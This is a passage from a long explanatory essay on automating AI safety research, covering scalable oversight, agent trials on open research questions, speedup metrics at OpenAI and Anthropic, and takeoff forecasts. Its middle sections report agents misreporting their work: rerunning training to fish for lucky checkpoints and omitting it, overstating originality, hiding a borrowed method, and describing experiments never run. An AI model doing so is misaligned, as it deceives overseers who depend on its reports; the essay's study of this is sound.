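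If a model is too weak to do much damage, its developer can discover mistakes in use and correct them, as in other sciences. The danger of early deployment therefore doesn't rule out automating safety research now, but it becomes more serious as models grow more capable and agents take over more of the judgement.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) says that people still make the main judgements. But agents already make many smaller ones. An agent that attacks a model to find weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees. Bowkis and colleagues expect later agents to invent the measures of success as well, and eventually to write the safety assessments. A flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that used it.

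### Using scorable research to improve the checks

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably before laboratories depend on them. One approach is to train agents on a related task that is easier to check and hope the skill carries over. For example, a developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it can then design better ones. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may only learn to predict their results.

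The other approach is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people check work they couldn't check unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges the point they disagree on.

A year earlier, Carlsmith had proposed a way to develop such methods. He thinks laboratories should be able to automate empirical safety research first, because experiments on AI models are quick and let researchers test their ideas. They could then use huge amounts of that research to improve methods for evaluating conceptual work. Carlsmith's standard for the early stages is fairly modest, since people have to recognise research that is as good as the best human experts' work, which is easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

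Several of his proposed experiments use questions whose answers are already known. A laboratory could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then use the model, with debate or some other method, to try to reach those results. If they succeeded, the method would have helped them judge work beyond their expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems people can't check.

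These experiments would answer part of the argument. Laboratories could drop any checking method that failed on questions with known answers, and would no longer have to choose one just because it sounds sensible. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar work, including tests on finished research that a model has never seen and on tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't. Both sides therefore largely agree on what researchers should do next.

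They differ more on how much success would prove. If a physicist uses debate to reach a correct result in string theory, the debate has made up for expertise that the physicist lacks but other people have. Nobody yet has comparable expertise about a new kind of model that may be scheming. Someone would still have to judge whether a method that worked in string theory would work on such a model, and that judgement is also hard to supervise. So although failure on known questions is a good reason to reject a method, success is a weaker reason to trust it.

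Debate also doesn't solve the problem of combining evidence. It works best when a conclusion depends on a chain of steps, because a judge can then check the step in dispute. A safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates that may share the same flaws, and there may be no single wrong step. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on forecasts of related events, where researchers can later check whether an agent accounted for the connections between them. These tests fit well with Carlsmith's plan, but they can't directly show how closely the pieces of evidence about a new model are connected.

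Even measuring how well people catch mistakes is difficult. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about an earlier paper by the same author, describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI output without telling them, to test whether they notice. The author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though something similar might.

Researchers also disagree about how much conceptual work laboratories need at the start. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances. He accepts that they would need a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and that assembling one is partly conceptual, but he thinks people might manage that part without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that an undetected error in that part could do the most damage.

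Carlsmith's plan gives us a good reason to start with research that people can check, but it would only reduce the problem to a smaller set of judgements. It also assumes that agents can do empirical research as well as the best human researchers, including the parts that nobody can score.

### Agents on open research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with what it calls a shadow evaluation. Agents were given the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so they couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote those papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' results.

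One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike the kind it can handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, separate GPU credits and full web access.

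Opus 4.8 did essentially all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

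But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the data-detection paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The agents then abandoned the best ideas after small, weak experiments. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. On the data-detection question, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one. It wrote a paper claiming that no signal inside the model would work, which the Toronto reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

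The agents had access to AI reviewers. One of these, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

This result is directly relevant to Carlsmith's plan, because if AI reviewers can recognise weak research, developers might use them to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

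Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, though they criticised basic reasoning as well as the choice of method. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team repeated the data-detection experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its Codex agent software to check whether their own tooling had caused the mistakes. Sol found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

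Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent something when they did have a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to develop a new training method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. SDPO shows a model feedback on its own attempt, such as an error message from a program. The model then reassesses the attempt using that feedback and learns from how its assessment changes (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

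Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure was 15%. Even that gain appeared to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the underlying model can do.

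Epoch set a high standard by choosing a human paper that had succeeded, and many human teams with the same budget might also have failed. But a scored experiment by the company Prime Intellect points to the same conclusion. It used several models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

The agents in Epoch's study also misrepresented their work. Both repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repetition only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention it in its own. Both agents' reports also overstated how original their methods were.

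Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind in the shadow evaluations. Sol took part in both studies, and in the shadow evaluation it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. A likely explanation for the difference is that Epoch gave it a number to beat, though one run in each setting isn't enough to be sure.

In both studies, people caught the main faults, so neither supports the claim that AI-made mistakes escape human review. But these people had unusual advantages. Kirgis and colleagues used reviewers who had already worked on the same question for months, and Epoch had a successful human method for comparison. A laboratory with a new safety question would have neither advantage.

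Newer models have done better but still fall short of humans. Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't acknowledge the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the human result, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that neither of these still newer models met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

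The same model can do much better on questions with checkable answers than on open ones. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study in which GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, at less than $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. Astra was also the best of nine agents tested on open questions from US national laboratories, according to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Decoder. Yet none of the agents' 135 papers met all the experts' requirements. The two tests covered different subjects and set different standards, so they don't measure the gap precisely. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, and several agents described experiments they had never run. A laboratory that gave open safety questions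 to such agents would first have to check that the experiments had taken place.

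## How research speedup is defined and measured

An agent that does sound research saves time only if people spend fewer hours on the whole project, including instructing the agent and checking its work. A true speedup counts all of those hours, but people often use the word for figures that cover much less.

### Four meanings of speedup

Suppose a safety team starts using agents to study deception. Within a month, agent activity rises tenfold, measured in hours run. A single task becomes faster when one researcher writes the code for a test in an hour instead of five. By the end of the year, output per researcher is three studies instead of two. The field as a whole may also progress faster, learning in one year what it would otherwise have learned in two.

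One kind of gain often doesn't lead to the others. Agents can run all night on a broken experiment. A researcher who saves four hours on code may spend them waiting for computing power. A third study adds little if it only repeats the second with another model. Companies report agent activity most often because they can measure it from their own logs. The field's progress matters most for safety but is hardest to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI.

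### How bottlenecks limit the gain

A simple formula connects the speed of single tasks to the speed of a whole project. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes this many times faster:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that isn't accelerated limits the overall speedup. If coding and running experiments take up half of a ten-week project, and agents make that half ten times faster, those five weeks shrink to half a week. The other five weeks remain, so the project takes five and a half weeks, a speedup of about 1.8. Even if the agents did their half instantly, the speedup would only be 2.

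The human half now takes up about 90% of the project. Doubling the agents' speed again would save a quarter of a week, while making the human half 10% faster would save almost half a week. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take a growing share of its researchers' effort and that computing power may become a tighter limit.

The formula can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that people do the same projects as before, one step at a time. With agents, they can think about the next experiment while the current one runs, or choose projects that need more code. The formula can also overestimate the speedup, because agents create extra work. If the team in the example spent an extra week reviewing its agents' output, the speedup would fall from 1.8 to 1.5.

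A large rise in code output is therefore hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cites Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code with the help of its Mythos model. Suppose coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Even if coding now took no time, staff could only finish twice as many projects and produce twice as much code. Something else must have changed for code output to rise eightfold. Agents may have sped up the other work, people may be testing ideas they would once have skipped, or the code may be longer.

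METR's Thomas Kwa used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers have become, though he noted that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. One reply to Kwa describes a company that tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before, so its measured output per person has risen a great deal while its progress has hardly changed.

### What OpenAI measured

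OpenAI published two sets of figures on its own research in 2026. The September set shows that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of researchers by usage were each using more than $7,000. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

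By October, median spending was $2,400 a day and agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Udinmwen reported that the top users spent up to $23,000 a day. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models write) in June 2026 as in November 2025.

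All of these figures measure agent activity. If a researcher sets five agents on the same bug and keeps one answer, the logs record the work of all five. Spending also rises when people switch to a more expensive model. At the $150 an hour that METR uses as a junior researcher's wage, $2,400 would pay for two days of human work. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the company values the agents' work.

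#### Success on delegated tasks

The share of tasks that agents complete is more direct evidence of whether individual tasks get faster. From March to October, the share completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success was higher for monitoring training runs (79%) than for inference code (25%).

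The speedup from using an agent depends on its success rate and on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its answer. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its answer takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher notices and does the task by hand. With a 23% success rate, the task would take 2.8 hours on average, a speedup of 1.07. At 46% it would take 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4, and at 79% the speedup would be about 2.7. The speedup can be larger if researchers delegate only the tasks they expect to go well, and smaller if they discover a failure late.

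The choice of what to delegate also makes the trend hard to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 40% of easy tasks and 6% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of both, the overall success rate is 23%. If nine in ten of the delegated tasks are easy, the rate rises to almost 37% with no improvement in the agents. Conversely, if researchers give better agents harder work, the success rate may not rise even though the agents have improved. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's task mix changed between March and October, so better models and better delegation could both explain the rise. The September figures suggest that researchers were shifting towards delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

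OpenAI's September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome its AI classifier couldn't determine. These are likely to include many of the fuzzy tasks that matter in safety research, such as interpreting an ambiguous result. The analysis counted tasks as successful even when people had helped, as they often did with longer tasks. The November percentages cover only unaided success, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

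#### Experiments and researchers' own views

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. This is a crude measure of output per researcher. OpenAI found that it rose along with the use of its Codex agents, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, which lets researchers run more experiments without any help from AI. The measure also leaves out quality, and many careless experiments may be worth less than a single good one.

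A more modest sign that agents save people time is that OpenAI researchers now ask other people for less technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and now spends the time improving other systems. The number of questions in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. This shows that a bottleneck is shrinking, though nobody can say how much that sped up the research.

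OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If output rises in proportion to headcount, and respondents meant that they'd be equally well off either way, six people with agents do the work of ten without them, so output per researcher is about 1.7 times as high. That is far less than the growth in agent activity might suggest. But the trade was hypothetical, and people who have organised their work around agents may find it hard to imagine a team without them.

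In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. These accounts are among OpenAI's few pieces of evidence about progress itself, since a new training idea can improve every later model. However, they are anecdotes about successes, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than its measures of activity.

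Anthropic's measure is closer to the p in the bottleneck formula. It is one of three metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, with each task weighted by the human time it takes. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision. If that 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, the speedup would be 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because supervision takes time. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the 26%.

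### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure the speed of single tasks without relying on people's impressions. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a speedup of about 0.84. The developers thought that AI was making them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

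The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The participants' mistaken impressions remain more relevant, because much of the later evidence on speedup comes from asking people how much faster they have become.

METR started another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks, a speedup of about 1.2, and the new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect. Bowley warns against quoting the 18% as a productivity gain, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because the developers had come to depend on AI.

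Some developers refused to join METR's trial because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without, which would have shown the largest speedup. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one.

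Developers who ran several agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Timing each task separately also leaves out the benefit of doing several at once. And when developers wrote more tests or documentation with AI than without it, the trial was no longer comparing the same work.

METR has suggested several ways around these problems, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials that give everyone the same task. Assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably deter even more of AI's heaviest users from taking part.

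### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys are cheaper and don't require anyone to give up their tools. In its May 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more the work is worth to the person, the team or its leaders). The two can differ widely. A researcher might use an agent to make ten charts in the time that one used to take. If the paper needs only two of them, the researcher has made charts ten times faster but only doubled the useful output.

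The self-reported figures that METR cites range from about twofold, in its own work, to about fourfold, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. Both reports include warnings to treat the figures with caution. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the question it asked staff and how long they spent answering. Redwood also wanted senior people at Anthropic to give their own estimates of a precise measure, such as "serial labor acceleration", which is roughly how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to get the same effect.

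In a May 2026 review, METR raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic staff survey. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The wording matters because "four times more productive" could describe the speed of someone's coding, the amount of work they finish or the pace of the whole company, and the bottleneck formula shows how much these can differ.

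Scientists' expectations are even weaker evidence of speedup. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and the reason they gave most often was faster research tasks. But reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and Liao and colleagues note that gains on some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other tasks remain bottlenecks.

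### Comparing agents and people by cost

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that doesn't rely on self-reports or require people to work without AI. Evaluators give an agent a problem that people have already worked on for a long time, then compare how much improvement the agent and the people get for the same money. Agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then run out, while people keep finding more. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people catch up with the agent.

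METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by a language model to calculate that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of a person's work, or roughly $2,500.

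METR then gave agents running on six models up to $10,000 each and five days to improve a record from March 2026. Repeated tests to rule out lucky runs showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no improvement.

The resulting horizons were $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but they depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

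| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents because their budgets included computing power for experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR left this cost out of the human figure because contestants had spent little on it. METR thinks a more economical set-up would have saved money without raising the best result much. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but said they were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for other models.

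Running an agent twice wouldn't necessarily double its gain. METR compares the work to picking apples when agents can reach only some of them. Once an agent has picked those, spending more money on it achieves very little, although a person can still reach the rest. This could explain why agents did so well in short searches for safety training methods but ran out of new ideas in Epoch's longer test.

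An expenditure horizon measures how well agents replace people, which isn't a speedup in any of the four senses. A researcher who leaves the easy improvements to agents and looks for the hard ones without them might work much faster than the researcher or the agents alone, but METR didn't test that combination. The models METR tested are also several versions behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the two curves will never cross, so there will be no horizon to measure.

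### Measuring the pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring faster progress, but it covers only capabilities research at one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts.

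The estimate is based on an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

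Faster progress could have causes other than AI assistance, such as more staff or more computing power. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. But there was no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

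In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor dprkay (2026) offers another reading of the published graph, in which a large jump with the first Mythos model is followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before. This reading also fits the data well. The jump may come from a single larger model and may not happen again, whereas a steeper slope would keep adding to the gain. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but the two readings imply different amounts of lasting acceleration.

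AP (2026) summarised the assessment as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured. A company's benchmark scores can rise twice as fast without its progress doubling on work that has no clear answer, and it may make no extra progress on keeping its models safe.

### The missing figure for safety research

None of these studies gives a separate speedup for safety research. OpenAI's "researchers" include everyone in its research organisation, even people who build infrastructure or manage projects. METR's trials timed open-source developers, and its assessment of Anthropic concerned capabilities. Chen and colleagues' agents beat 28 safety researchers in a contest, but the contest didn't compare the same research with and without AI.

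The bottleneck formula can at least show what such a figure would depend on. In a hypothetical safety project, coding and running experiments take 40% of the time, designing tests takes 30%, and interpreting the results takes 30%. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times faster and the design one and a half times faster, but don't speed up the interpretation, the project takes 4% + 20% + 30% = 54% as long as before, a speedup of about 1.9. If people also need 50% more time to interpret results they didn't produce themselves, the speedup drops to about 1.4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a safety team with superb coding agents could still gain little if its members had to re-examine everything the agents did.

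A trial could replace the invented numbers with measured ones. Researchers could give several teams the same safety question, let half of them use agents, and have experts grade the results without knowing which teams used them. Many safety researchers now work with agents every day, so the organisers would struggle, as METR did, to find people willing to work without them. They would also have to wait to learn whether the findings held up on later models, because a faster result only counts as a speedup if it is correct.

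## How soon, and whether gradually or abruptly

Some people who want safety researchers to build tools now argue that research automation is unlikely to be a "phase change", in which AI helps researchers a little more each year and then suddenly becomes able to do research alone. If automation is gradual, researchers can learn to work with agents as the agents improve, but an abrupt change may bring much of the help and much of the danger within a few months.

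People who disagree about how soon or how abruptly AI safety research will be automated often have different changes in mind. A new model might be able to do kinds of research that its predecessor couldn't do at all. An organisation might hand most of its research to agents within months, even though the agents' abilities had grown steadily. Or the field might begin to learn in a month what used to take a year.

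Agents' abilities have mostly grown quickly but without great leaps. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) examines the length of software task, measured in human working time, that agents complete half the time. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but there were no very large jumps, even though companies had by then trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. The most likely exception since then is Anthropic's first Mythos model, which is well above the earlier trend in dprkay's reading of METR's graph.

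The share of work that agents do could cross a real threshold even if it grows smoothly. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that removing all the people from any major industry has always cut its output to zero, because machines such as ploughs and combine harvesters need people to run them. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can just barely keep an industry going alone. AI research might reach adequacy and still go very badly without people. Full automation, by Cotra's much higher standard, means that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. The pace of research might change a great deal between those two points or hardly at all.

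### How a steady rise can end in a jump

The bottleneck formula shows how the pace of research can jump even when nothing else changes abruptly. Suppose AI does its part of a project 100 times faster than people, and the rest takes as long as before. The table shows how long a project that used to take 100 days would then take, and how the speedup would differ if AI were only ten times faster.

| Share of work automated | Time the project takes | Speedup | Speedup if AI is only 10 times faster |
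|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 2.0 days | 50 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 | 10 |

In a project that would take 100 days without automation, each extra percentage point of work automated saves about one day. That hardly matters at first, but once the project is down to two days, saving one more doubles the speed. If the automated share rises by ten points every six months, going from 50% to 60% raises the speedup from 2.0 to only 2.5, while going from 90% to 100% raises it from 9 to 100. A manager who tracked only the share of work automated would see steady progress and miss this acceleration.

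The late jump depends on AI being far faster than people at its part of the work. If AI is only ten times faster, automating the last tenth of a project less than doubles the speed. The jump also requires that no slow steps remain. If a fifth of the project is waiting for training runs that can't be sped up, automating everything else makes the project only 4.8 times faster.

The work that AI takes over last is probably the hardest to automate, so the share of research that AI does may not rise steadily to the end. In safety research, that work is likely to include interpreting ambiguous results and deciding whether to trust a model. Agents could quickly progress to doing 90% of the work on a safety project and then stay at that level for years.

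### What could keep the pace gradual

Computing power is the most important physical limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much it matters by working backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on methods that use that power more efficiently. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two thirds.

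Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in which case the rate of improvement grows with the square root of researchers' speed. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers would now need to work perhaps ten times as fast.

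Under the same square-root relationship, researchers who worked 100 times as fast would improve their methods only ten times as fast, unless they also got more computing power for experiments. Full automation could still produce a large acceleration, but a much smaller one than the table suggests.

A tenfold speedup today is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The work that Claude led at Anthropic in August could account for a speedup of only about 1.35 times, so a tenfold speedup would require Claude to speed up most of the remaining work enormously too. Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold speedup in October, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that this figure comes from informal polls answered with emoji reactions on Slack.

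Tadepalli tests such figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI's survey asked a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of about 1.3 times for each researcher, which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10% to 12%.

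The 1.3 is lower than the 1.7 suggested by the headcount figure alone, because Tadepalli assumes one person working twice as fast adds more than two people, who have to coordinate. The 1.3 probably understates AI's total effect, because the survey compared current models with GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped. The survey also covered OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. Tadepalli too thinks the true figure is higher, though not by much.

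If researchers' speed explains less of the acceleration, faster growth in computing power for experiments may explain more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli argues that it didn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more computing power. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli estimates that doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even with no change in AI's help. Tadepalli therefore expects experiment compute to matter about as much as AI assistance. A company has to buy or rent the chips, so it can't keep raising that growth rate for long, and an acceleration from this source would probably level off.

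#### Judgement that improves slowly

AI agents' uneven abilities could slow progress even when computing power is plentiful. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research as a chain in which researchers test ideas in small experiments, run the best one at full scale, and hope the measured improvement is valuable in practice. An agent can learn to predict which small results will hold up at full scale, because the full-scale run shows which ones did. Learning whether the measurement captured anything valuable is much harder, because it takes real-world use and someone has to notice when an agent has gamed the test.

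In ronbodkin's main scenario, AI improves at the first skill by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and at the second by half a standard deviation. A gain of three standard deviations would make an average researcher roughly the best in 700, while half a standard deviation would put them in the top third. With these rates, the model predicts that in February 2029 AI will become better than top experts at virtually everything. If both skills improve at the faster rate, the predicted date is June 2027.

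A single assumption about how quickly agents' judgement improves thus accounts for a difference of 20 months, and nobody has measured that rate. The slower rate fits the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did the engineering well but abandoned good ideas too early. However, two rejected papers can't show how quickly agents' judgement is improving.

People may also slow research because they insist on making certain decisions, as OpenAI's researchers still do. This bottleneck may be partly the laboratory's choice, and competition could quickly lead it to let agents make more of these decisions before it has good evidence that the agents make them well.

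### How the pace could compound

Progress would become abrupt if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner. Suppose AI software that is twice as good does research twice as fast, and the last doubling took twelve months. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each needs two and a half times as much, because good ideas are running out, the next takes fifteen months and the one after that almost nineteen. Some forecasters call the accelerating case a "software-only singularity", since it would not require more hardware.

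Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very rapidly, and a naive extrapolation of it implies superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. However, most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers.

Tadepalli separately objects to inferring superintelligence from fast AI research. AI that excels at AI research might still lack data from law, medicine or management, and collecting that data could take a long time. METR's findings can't settle this because they concern only how fast AI improves AI.

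### Dated goals and forecasts

OpenAI has the most definite public schedule. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it declared the goal met, based on its own measurements. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were still failing at more than half of the delegated tasks lasting four to eight hours, at least when nobody helped them, though a system that often needs help can still meet OpenAI's definition.

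OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision and, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the date an "internal goal" in October 2025 and warned that the company might miss it, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

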